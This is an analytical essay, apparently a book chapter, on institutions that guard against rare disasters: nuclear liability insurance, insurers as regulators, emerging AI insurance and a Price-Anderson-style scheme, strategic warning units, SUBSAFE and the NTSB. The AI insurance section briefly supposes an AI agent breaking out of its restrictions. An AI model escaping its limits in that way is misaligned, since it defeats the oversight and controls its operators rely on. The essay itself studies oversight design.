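Insurers cannot learn the chance of a reactor disaster from claims, because there have been almost none. Engineers' precursor estimates can partly make up for the missing data. Trout thinks insurers have priced the risk well anyway. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. That was about fifty times the rate in the government's 1975 risk study, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' rate more accurate.

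This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because Three Mile Island had already happened by 1981 and the industry's accident record alone gave almost the same figure. Premiums also have to cover inspectors, smaller claims and the cost of keeping capital ready. If today's average site premium paid only for expected losses, it would imply a full $500 million loss about once in 330 site-years. American plants have run for many more site-years than that without one.

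The caps cause a different error, because they leave the worst outcomes out of the price. A plant might have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, and 1 in 100,000 of one that does $200 billion. The expected damage is $1 million a year from the smaller accident and $2 million from the larger. ANI would pay $500 million in either case, so the smaller accident costs it an expected $500,000 a year and the larger only $5,000, which gives it a hundred times more reason to prevent the smaller one. Even with the owners' layer, the industry would bear only about 8 per cent of the expected cost of the larger accident.

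Neither a plant's owner nor its insurer pays for damage above the cap, so the owner has no incentive to consider that cost. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) goes further, arguing that the cap and the pooling together give owners no incentive to consider the cost of hazards peculiar to their own plants. That overstates the problem, because ANI can charge a badly run plant more, and an owner whose reactor melts down loses the reactor.

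Insurers can also relax in quiet periods. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, although earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

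The Covid-19 pandemic divided insurers in a similar way. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even when the odds are uncertain. Having money at risk did not make them recognise the danger.

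### Private regulators or bystanders

In their influential *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers, acting as private regulators, could create better incentives for safety than governments because they are better at gathering and using information about risk. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. According to a review in Jotwell, they see competition as a large part of what motivates insurers to reduce risk. Car insurers, for example, tested how well vehicles withstood crashes long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

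Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard but think the wider claim exaggerates what they achieve. They partly blame competition. If an insurer spends $100,000 on making a factory safer, and this cuts expected losses from $200,000 to $140,000 a year, it recovers $60,000 in the first year. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory cover for $150,000 and take the customer, so the first insurer may not make the improvements at all. Insurers competing hard for business may also set premiums too low to pay for careful inspection.

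Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any harm, because they pay only when a client is legally responsible. Trout cites research on cyber insurance that found insurers helped firms reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who buried damaging findings. A client that learns to keep problems off the record will have fewer near misses to study.

Car insurance can make driving more or less safe. One study of American drivers found that insurance led to more traffic deaths, while another found that drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer.

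The two sides disagree less about specialised insurers. Even the sceptics grant that such insurers can reduce losses, and nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose members gain directly from one another's care. The effect of insurance also depends on the kind of risk. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes makes firms pollute more, whereas insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to make them more careful.

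Nuclear insurance is a poor example of competition, since ANI and NEIL are each the only seller of the cover that owners must buy. It fits the sceptics' explanation at least as well, because neither has to worry that a plant it has made safer will switch to a cheaper insurer. But a monopoly can also hold standards back. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a sole liability insurer may prefer that the industry's standards do not rise. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was no more careless than its competitors.

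### Cover for AI in late 2026

Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about whether it is covered, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Other insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has written exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI (National Law Review, *The AI Exclusion Wave*). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no financial reason to inspect AI systems.

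A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures customers against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Two start-ups with links to the Lloyd's of London market, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also specialise in it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often run simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes before they agree to cover it, which amounts to an audit.

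These tests are the closest AI equivalent of Hartford's boiler inspections, but they mostly concern errors that might lead a customer to file a claim. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. An AI agent that breaks out of its restrictions could fall outside such a policy when it is most dangerous.

The largest developers cannot buy enough cover at any price. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said that they would pay for billions of dollars of it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, one of these developers, conceded in the filing for its stock market listing that even the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" for a catastrophic AI incident.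 Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for even a far smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Trout adds that developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. No insurer therefore now has both the money at stake and the access to monitor catastrophic AI risk as ANI and NEIL monitor reactors. The specialists could develop the necessary skills, but with coverage limited to $50 million, they have little reason to study an accident that would cost thousands of times as much.

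### Copying the nuclear scheme

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, in which private insurers and the industry would pay first and the government would cover the rest. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of advanced models, which would partly make up for the lack of claims data.

Trout's narrower proposal would have Congress require only the few companies at the frontier to insure themselves, for perhaps $2 billion or more each, against a short list of catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not use its own insurance subsidiary, which would have little reason to restrain its parent. Lawmakers would encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if the developers refused, threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive pool.

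After talking to insurers, Trout expects that ordinary companies might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, but would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He thinks the major developers could afford the high premiums, and that a mutual would charge less. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more developers buy insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

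An AI mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If six developers had to provide the same $15 billion as the reactor owners, each would owe $2.5 billion, and the one that caused the accident might be bankrupt. But each developer would bear a sixth of any loss, so it would have a much stronger reason to watch the others than the owner of one of 95 reactors has.

AI developers might also find it harder than nuclear utilities do to let one another inspect their work. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as utilities have done in the nuclear industry. But an engineer from one AI company who inspected another's unreleased model would learn things that would be very valuable to his own employer. The mutual would probably need its own permanent inspectors, with restrictions on where they could work next.

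Insurers and developers would also have to agree on what the policy covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much coverage to provide for incidents of different severity. If a criminal uses a model to help attack a power grid, a court may have to decide how much of the damage the developer caused, whereas the source of a radiation leak is usually clearer.

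A government backstop could also make monitoring worse. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policies that make insurance speed up AI adoption rather than slow it. Lawmakers who cared only about adoption could promise to pay for disasters and ask for nothing in return. The US oil spill fund comes close to this, since its main income is a fixed tax per barrel that is the same for careful and careless companies. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

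Lawmakers could make access for inspectors a condition of any backstop and set a minimum number of inspections each year, so that a mutual's members could not vote to cut inspections after a decade without claims. They could also require the insurer to send serious findings to a regulator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) does not claim that insurers could fully replace regulation. The regulator would still have to deal with disasters larger than any policy limit.

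## Strategic warning units

Some governments that fear a surprise attack have given a small staff the sole job of recognising the threat. This staff provides strategic warning, the intelligence services' term for notice of a major threat early enough for leaders to prepare.

A warning staff works apart from the analysts who follow daily events. Those analysts have to say what is most likely, which on almost every day of a quiet period is that nobody will attack. A warning analyst asks whether the same facts would also fit preparations for an attack. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article from the CIA's archives, describes the job as the "steady contemplation" of ominous cases that sometimes take courage to argue for.

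*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article from the late 1950s, draws on Patton's years in the American warning system. He thought officers found it hardest to stay watchful in calm periods and as a crisis faded. An agency could try to teach all its staff to look for signs of war, but Patton compared this to a campaign against sin and feared that success might make everyone's reports alarmist. He preferred a few officers who thought only about warning, relied on others for expertise, and kept pressing colleagues to take scraps of evidence seriously.

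Patton wanted these officers to assume, knowing they might be wrong, that the enemy was looking for a good moment to attack, might choose a time of international calm, and might attack with forces that Americans would consider too weak. Under these assumptions, any military exercise could be a rehearsal or a cover for moving troops into position.

### The American watch

In the late 1940s, American officials formed an informal "Check List" group to look for signs of Soviet military action. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* recounts that by January 1950 the Army thought the group was not enough and wanted to reconsider a State Department proposal for a Watch Committee. The government created the committee and later gave it a permanent staff, the National Indications Center.

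By the time Patton wrote, the center had a staff of 25 and an intelligence officer on duty at all hours. Agencies sifted their information from Friday to Monday and held preparatory meetings on Tuesday. On Wednesday the committee, made up of senior officers from each agency, reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. The agencies commented on Thursday, and a printed report went out on Friday.

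Patton admitted that the procedure could be cumbersome. But it made senior people consider the danger of war every week, even when nothing had happened, and gave them practice at settling disagreements. In one crisis, the committee got a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being called together.

The weekly report also had to satisfy every agency, and critics complained for years that it contained only what all of them could accept. CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) says that the committee never really changed how it worked despite this criticism. *The Watch Committee*, an undated CIA memorandum, says that some of the information the center's staff needed arrived late, came only through unofficial contacts, or never came.

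In March 1975 the government replaced both bodies with a Special Assistant for Strategic Warning and a staff of ten analysts. The staff could publish its own interpretation and note where the agencies disagreed. In an emergency the Special Assistant could warn the President directly and inform the Director of Central Intelligence at the same time. But the regular report went from weekly to monthly, and the staff's formal task covered only military action by the Soviet Union, its allies, China or North Korea, so it had no duty to watch for a revolution like the one in Iran that overthrew an American ally four years later.

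At the end of the 1970s the government created a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official with broader responsibilities. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the post in 2011. He had been cutting functions that were neither core missions nor required by law or executive order, according to FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. He also appointed a manager for each region and subject, who was accountable for all the intelligence agencies' work on it, as *Change and Continuity* explains. Warning became one of many duties for people whose main job was something else.

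This suited a belief long held at the CIA that "every analyst is a warning analyst". Davis, who joined the CIA in 1956, quotes it from the agency's guidance, which also held that sound analysis was the best assurance of good warning. The argument has some merit and resembles Naval Reactors' view that safety should be everyone's job. A Korea specialist may notice an oddity that a generalist would miss, and other analysts may stop looking for danger if a separate unit does it for them. But Naval Reactors backs its principle with examinations and inspections. Without such checks, a Korea specialist who is also responsible for warning can neglect it for years before anyone notices.

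Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, argues for having both. He wants every agency to keep a "warning mindset", which focuses on what is possible and not only on what is probable. He also lists four jobs that somebody has to do: explore new threats, track known ones, support commanders during a crisis, and deliver warnings persuasively to those who can act.

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which had once included the warning officer. A council assessment made public days earlier had contradicted the President's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. In August she announced plans to cut her own office by more than 40 per cent, and she closed the group that wrote the council's long-range forecasts.

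### Indicator lists

Warning analysts decide during calm periods what they would expect to see before an attack. Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the enemy must take before it is ready to fight, and an indication as evidence that it has taken that action. Sending field hospitals towards a border would be an indicator, and a traveller's report of hospital trucks on the road would be an indication.

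Cynthia Grabo, who worked on the American watch for decades, gave the fullest account of the method in a handbook for warning analysts, later published as *Anticipating Surprise*. Analysts might use the method to watch a country that may invade its neighbour, for example.

Strategic warning units begin by listing what a country would have to do to prepare for war, drawing on its military doctrine, its past wars and logic. Patton's colleagues sorted such actions into stages. Expanding an army's capabilities over several years belongs to the earliest stage, because a government may do it without meaning to fight. Moving fuel, ammunition and blood supplies forward comes much later. The later actions matter more if they are expensive or disruptive, because a government is unlikely to take them for show.

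The analysts then work out who might see each action. Patton's group planned separate lists for diplomats, radio monitors and train passengers. An embassy employee in Moscow might notice that some subway stations had closed and that fire engines had left their usual stations, which could mean the city was preparing for an air raid.

Analysts enter reports in a chronology as they arrive, even those that seem trivial. Patton's staff kept card files by date, subject and likely target, and charted events on rolls of "shelf-paper". A chronology can place a cancelled harvest leave in March near a rail shortage in April, even if different specialists handled the two reports and neither thought theirs was important.

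Next the analysts compare the whole pattern with competing explanations. A military exercise might account for the troops and the fuel, but probably not for the blood supplies. The analysts ask what else they should see if the country means to invade, and send collectors to look for it. Grabo insisted that analysts should not wait to warn until they know the date of the attack, which is often the last thing they can discover.

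Finally, they tell somebody who can act. Patton's warnings became stronger in steps. An early one might convey only unease, a later one would be that war might be close if certain further things happened, and the last would be that an attack was coming.

A lack of indications on the list does not prove that nothing is happening. Patton conceded that lists quickly become obsolete, and his group had not yet produced a satisfactory one for missiles, which an enemy could launch with little visible preparation. The method also works poorly when forces are already in place near a disputed border and need only a political decision to act. A supervisor could check that watchers still read the reports closely by planting false indications among them, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

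### Why most warnings are wrong

Suppose that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The warning unit gives notice before 90 per cent of attacks, and it also warns wrongly in 5 per cent of the years without one. The chance that a given warning is right is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 0.27

or 27 per cent. In a century such a unit would issue about seven warnings, of which about five would be false. The unit is nevertheless very useful. A warning raises the estimated chance of an attack from 2 to 27 per cent, and a year without one lowers it to about 0.2 per cent.

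Catching more attacks hardly improves the share of warnings that are right. If a unit caught every attack, 29 per cent of its warnings would be right. If it instead cut its false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent of quiet years, 65 per cent would be right. But if it did so by requiring more evidence before issuing a warning, it could miss more attacks.

A better remedy is to look for a second sign. If another source is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, agreement between the two raises the chance of an attack to 87 per cent. This is why analysts ask collectors to look for the next item on the list. But real signs are seldom independent, because one large exercise can produce troop movements, fuel convoys and radio silence together.

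### When a warning is worth acting on

A leader does not need to believe that an attack is likely in order to prepare for it. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *C* the cost of preparing, and *L* the loss that preparation would avoid if the attack came. Preparing always costs *C*, and on average it saves *p* × *L*. It is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/L

If a partial mobilisation costs $100 million and would avoid $2 billion of losses, it is worthwhile when a warning has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. A leader should then act on every warning from the unit described above, even though nearly three in four are wrong. Over a century, this would cost about $670 million and avoid about $3.6 billion of losses. Staying mobilised every year would cost $10 billion and avoid $4 billion.

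If mobilising cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and a 27 per cent warning would not justify it. A cheaper response might still make sense. If cancelling leave and dispersing aircraft cost $20 million and would avoid $500 million of losses, a 4 per cent chance would be enough to justify it. Warnings are therefore more useful when leaders have several responses ready, not just full mobilisation or nothing.

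The savings accumulate over a century, but a leader may hold office for five years. In that time he has about a 22 per cent chance of receiving at least one false alarm from the unit and about a 9 per cent chance of receiving a correct warning. After a false alarm he faces angry reservists, lost production and ridicule in the newspapers, while the unit's benefit will probably go to a successor.

Leaders also have good reason to trust a unit less after a false alarm, because careless units raise more of them than good units do. But they may lose too much trust, since even a very good unit's warnings will usually be wrong. A correct warning can also look false. If troops mobilise and the enemy calls off its attack, the public sees only an expensive call-up and no war.

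In spring 1973, Israel's chief of staff took reports of a coming Egyptian attack seriously and put the army on alert at considerable cost, while the head of military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, and the intelligence chief's reputation improved. In October, Egypt disguised its build-up as an exercise. He again thought war unlikely, and held that view until the last day. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had mobilised most of its reserves.

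### Betts and his critics

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent such failures. The evidence is ambiguous, so honest analysts often qualify their judgements, and leaders can read the qualifications as permission to wait. Leaders also often dismiss correct estimates. Betts therefore blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders and less on analysts who missed relevant data.

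Betts also thought that reforms decay, and that the usual ones create new problems while solving old ones. Worst-case analysis produces more false alarms. An official devil's advocate can become easy to ignore because everyone knows that his job is to argue against the prevailing view. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of Betts's later book, relates his similar doubts about new centres that combine analysis from several agencies. Such centres can reduce competition between analysts and turn into large bureaucracies that are hard to remove.

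The American record before the 1973 war counts against putting most of the blame on leaders. Batchelder recalls in *Combating Surprise* that the intelligence agencies judged in a post-mortem that their own analysis was "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Leaders who accepted that analysis had not ignored a warning, because nobody had given them one.

Proctor replies that a warning has to persuade and bring about a decision. On this view, an analyst who buries an accurate warning on page nine has also failed. But an analyst who learns which phrases frighten ministers may use them too often. Davis wanted intelligence officers and policymakers to share the work of warning, so that leaders would take part in a judgement before they had to act on it.

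Critics can also question the choice of cases, because historians study surprise attacks much more closely than attacks that a warning averted, which may leave no trace. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that outcomes can fall anywhere between full success and complete failure. For example, a government that reacts two days late may still evacuate a border town. Betts may be right that some failures are inevitable, but a country is still better off being surprised once in fifty years than once in ten.

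### Israel's contrarian unit

After the 1973 war, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, criticised Israeli intelligence for clinging to an assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had acquired better long-range weapons. Military intelligence then set up a small review department known as *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. Its officers write papers that challenge the prevailing assessment, and can send them to the head of military intelligence and to political leaders without the agreement of the analysts they criticise.

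The department still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In February 2025 the army published summaries of its own inquiries, which found that officers had for years assumed that Hamas was deterred, preferred calm, and could not carry out a large invasion. Journalists had already reported that Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst pointed out that a Hamas exercise matched the plan, but a colonel called the scenario imaginary.

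Betts's argument fits this case only if the colonel counts as a recipient of the warning. The analyst had noticed and understood the signs, but the warning failed inside the army before any minister had to decide. A large intelligence service has many such recipients, and any of them can stop a warning.

The review department's papers are secret, so outsiders cannot properly judge its part in the failure. If it challenged the assumption about Hamas and its superiors ignored it, Israel needs to change how superiors respond to such challenges. If it shared the assumption, the problem is who works there and how long they stay, because officers trained in the same service may struggle to imagine that all of it is wrong. A permanent contrarian unit can also start writing objections only because they are required, while its readers file them away without considering them.

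### Being heard

A warning unit needs to be able to reach the people who can act without going through those whose judgement it questions. The 1975 arrangement allowed this in emergencies. A junior analyst needs a similar way to bypass a sceptical colonel. The unit also needs a legal right to other agencies' information, so that it does not depend on favours, as the National Indications Center sometimes did.

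Access alone would not stop a leader from ignoring a warning. A law could require him to reply in writing within a few days, saying what he will do or what further evidence would change his mind. Analysts would learn from his reply which indicator to look for next, and he would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told him. To keep the duty manageable, it should apply only to formal warnings, perhaps limited to a few each year.

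The head of the unit also needs protection after a false alarm, such as a fixed term and a rule that only a panel can remove him, not the leader whom the warning embarrassed. His performance should still be judged, but one warning every fifteen years is far too few to judge it by. The unit could record probabilities for smaller, more frequent events, such as border clashes and unannounced exercises, and the panel could check whether events rated at 30 per cent happened about 30 per cent of the time. A good score on border clashes would not prove that the unit could foresee a war, but it would give a leader some reason to listen after a false alarm. Governments that monitor AI incidents could test their own watchers in the same way.

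## Investigation boards, training and commemoration

Hardly any of the Israeli officers who misjudged Hamas in 2023 could have served in the 1973 war, when their predecessors made a similar mistake. An institution that guards against rare disasters eventually loses everyone who remembers the last one, so it must pass the lessons to people who were not there. It can write them into rules, retell the story every year, or pay investigators to keep following up on their recommendations.

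The US Navy has relied on rules and on retelling past accidents to stay vigilant since it lost the submarine USS Thresher in April 1963. SUBSAFE, the safety program it set up afterwards, is the fullest example of how the two methods work, though it has also had lapses.

### Rules that outlast witnesses

In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the shipyard could have known before Thresher sailed that many of the submarine's pipe joints might be weak. The boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the boat, and 14 per cent fell below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher had more than 400 substandard joints.

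Experts still debate exactly what happened. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that some acoustic specialists doubt the official account, because a leak at that depth should have been audible on recordings of the sinking. The Navy did not need to settle this before acting, because its investigators had found poor specifications, workmanship, maintenance and operating procedures that all needed correcting.

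The U.S. Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, within two months of losing the USS Thresher in April 1963, and issued certification rules that December. It changed the rules 37 times over the next 11 years, then collected them in a manual that it still updates and uses.

Certification is meant only to ensure that a submarine keeps the sea out and can return to the surface if it floods. When a shipyard replaces a valve on a seawater pipe, for example, someone must authorise the job and specify the steps. The workers record the valve's material and the test results, and sign their names. Someone who did not do the work then checks the record. If the record is incomplete, the Navy has no basis for certifying the repair, however well the workers did it.

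The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs the program, they can go back to the quarry a metal came from. An engineer who joins twenty years later can check what the pipe is made of without finding anyone who remembers installing it.

SUBSAFE also divides authority among three offices. A program manager is responsible for a boat's cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and rules on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Any of them can halt certification until the others resolve its objection. Unlike shuttle managers, a program manager who is running late cannot grant himself a waiver. NASA (2002) found the safety office relatively immune to budget pressure and summed up the reason as "no certification, no submarine". But the office answered to the same admiral as the managers of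 submarines already in service.

### Complacency after twenty years

In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE, and the next year it set up the safety office as an independent body within its submarine directorate. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed. A group of senior reviewers then examined the submarine facilities, and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. Sullivan testified that the reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and that people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

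Standards slipped little more than twenty years after Thresher sank, while many people could still remember the disaster. Audits and component failures exposed the problem.

Auditors now examine each boat's records and a sample of its equipment after construction or a major overhaul. They also visit shipyards, engineering offices and NAVSEA's own headquarters to check procedures and watch work in progress.

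In April 2026 the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* found the Navy's SUBSAFE oversight effective on three attack submarines. In June 2023, assessors had rated the SUBSAFE program aboard USS New Hampshire below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of which the crew had to correct before the boat sailed again. The crew met the deadlines. Naval Sea Systems Command audits of one program office in 2024 and 2025 produced 15 recommendations, and the office had completed 14 by April 2026.

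The Atlantic submarine force's own audits found much less. It audited two squadrons' oversight six times in three years and rated every category satisfactory each time. The squadrons may supervise their boats well, or the auditors may have stopped looking hard. The Inspector General relied mainly on interviews and paperwork, including only four repair records from two boats. These sources are good evidence that people carry out the checks, but weaker evidence that the checks would catch a hidden fault.

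### Retelling the loss

NAVSEA's submarine staff must take SUBSAFE training every year. They watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. The Navy also teaches about Challenger and the 1988 fire aboard the submarine USS Bonefish. Every April, staff hold a remembrance where they set a table for the dead and ring a ship's bell (NAVSEA, 2025).

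The Navy also names the attitudes it wants people to guard against. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014) lists three: ignorance, which is not knowing; arrogance, which includes presuming to know things the facts do not support; and complacency, which is satisfaction with past success combined with unawareness of present danger. More recent messages add denial. Shared words may make it easier for a junior engineer to object, since calling a decision complacent is less drastic than accusing a superior of negligence.

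*USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) quotes a command message acknowledging that staff were all pressing "to support the pace needed" and telling them that SUBSAFE's standards had not changed. Staff hear the recording once a year, though they probably feel pressure to keep up the pace every day.

*Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019) reports a 2019 lecture in which Sullivan described a cycle. A tragedy leads to reforms, and the reforms lead to success. After a couple of generations, managers who did not experience the tragedy become complacent, until the next one. *Combating the Curse of Complacency* (Taylor, 2018) recounts a talk to shipyard staff by Joe Yurso, a watch officer at Thresher's shipyard when the boat sank. Yurso said that nobody still working for the Navy had experienced the loss, and he worried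 that pressure to build submarines faster and more cheaply would tempt people to take shortcuts.

NAVSEA has also tried to overlap generations of engineers. By 1998 it was losing about 750 engineers a year. It won approval to hire more graduates than it had posts for, so that older staff could train them before leaving. By 2002 it had hired 1,000 engineers, a net gain of 300. A young engineer who works beside an older one can ask why a rule exists, which isn't possible with a video.

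It is hard to know whether the recording makes anyone inspect a weld more carefully, because the whole headquarters submarine staff takes the training and there is no untrained group to compare them with.

### The record and the Scorpion

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since then, when at the old rate it would have lost about 21.

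This comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it is. Seven of the 16 submarines sank after collisions, which certification does not prevent. Only three of the losses came between 1946 and 1963. According to Cox, one of those boats caught fire and a ship rammed the second. The third, Thresher, probably sank because a pipe failed.

One such loss in 18 years would imply about 3.5 in the 63 years since. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of none would be

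e^(−3.5) = 0.03

or 3 per cent. Something probably did make flooding less dangerous, and SUBSAFE is the obvious candidate. But an estimate based on one accident could be far off. The calculation also assumes that flooding did not sink USS Scorpion.

Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and without SUBSAFE certification. *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999), an article printed in the Congressional Record, attributes the missing certification to the Navy's choice of the boat in 1966 for a trial of shorter, cheaper overhauls. Scorpion's overhaul took eight months and cost $3.2 million, while a standard one took almost two years and cost more than $20 million. To save time in the shipyard, the Navy postponed some of the SUBSAFE work, and it did not expect to certify the boat fully until 1974. Scorpion sailed without a working emergency system for blowing water out of its ballast tanks, so the Navy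 restricted how deep it could dive.

The court of inquiry concluded that the missing work had nothing to do with the loss. Sullivan likewise told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. But NAVSEA says the cause of the sinking is unknown, and if so, nobody can be sure that certification would have made no difference. Bradley suspects flooding, but his case is circumstantial. The court listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes.

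The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, as it often says, but that record leaves out a submarine that sank after the Navy had postponed its certification. The Navy approved the postponement only three years after the loss of Thresher, when nobody could have forgotten the disaster, because it wanted more submarines at sea during the Cold War and the war in Vietnam. This case fits well with Vaughan's argument about NASA, that pressure from above explains more than fading memory does.

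The Soviet navy is a rough comparison. *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (Oxford University Press) counts at least 15 Soviet accidents after 1963 that destroyed a submarine or badly damaged its reactor. Soviet designers took greater technical risks, so the contrast is at least as much evidence for conservative design as for SUBSAFE.

### Boards that can only recommend

SUBSAFE serves one fleet with one owner, whereas in aviation thousands of companies and several agencies have to learn from one another's accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helps them do so. It opened in 1967 and investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules.

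The NTSB's lack of regulatory power helps it last. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to blame its own rules or inspectors, whereas the NTSB can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration freely. Airlines also have less to gain from capturing the board, because it cannot loosen rules for them. Its investigators have enough work to keep their skills in years without a major crash. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board adopted 1,436 investigative reports that year.

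The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tracks the response to each of its recommendations. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires it to send Congress a yearly list of recommendations to the Transportation Secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed after an unacceptable response, with any explanation they gave. Officials can refuse a recommendation, but the refusal goes on record. A recommendation can also stay open after the people who first resisted it have left. The NTSB called for automatic systems to stop trains after a head-on collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Congress required them in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

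According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable in 2025, an acceptance rate of 88 per cent. An old AVweb item, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives almost 82 per cent for roughly the first 12,100 recommendations. The 2025 rate leaves out open recommendations. If recipients had accepted 60 of 100 recommendations, rejected 10 and not yet settled 30, the rate would be 86 per cent, although only 60 had led to changes. The board could also raise its rate by recommending changes that are easier to make.

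In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once. The board's final report, in January 2026, made 50 more recommendations. Six months later many of the serious safety gaps remained, according to the NTSB, which could publicise the delay but not end it. The Senate and the House had passed different bills in response, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

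The NTSB also faces the same pressures as other agencies. Its staff fell from 445 in the 2024 budget year to 416 in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman in May 2025.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the NTSB, has had a much harder time. It investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants and, like the NTSB, can only make recommendations. President Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed abolishing it, but Congress kept funding it. His 2026 budget request proposed closing it again. The board has also been short of members, with only one of its five seats filled in 2020.

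Since the two boards have similar powers, the difference probably depends on who would miss them. Members of Congress fly often, but few live near a refinery. The Chemical Safety Board also handles far fewer accidents, so it has less routine work to show in a quiet year. An outside investigator of AI incidents could face the same difficulty if most incidents happened inside companies without affecting the public.

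### How long a flood is remembered

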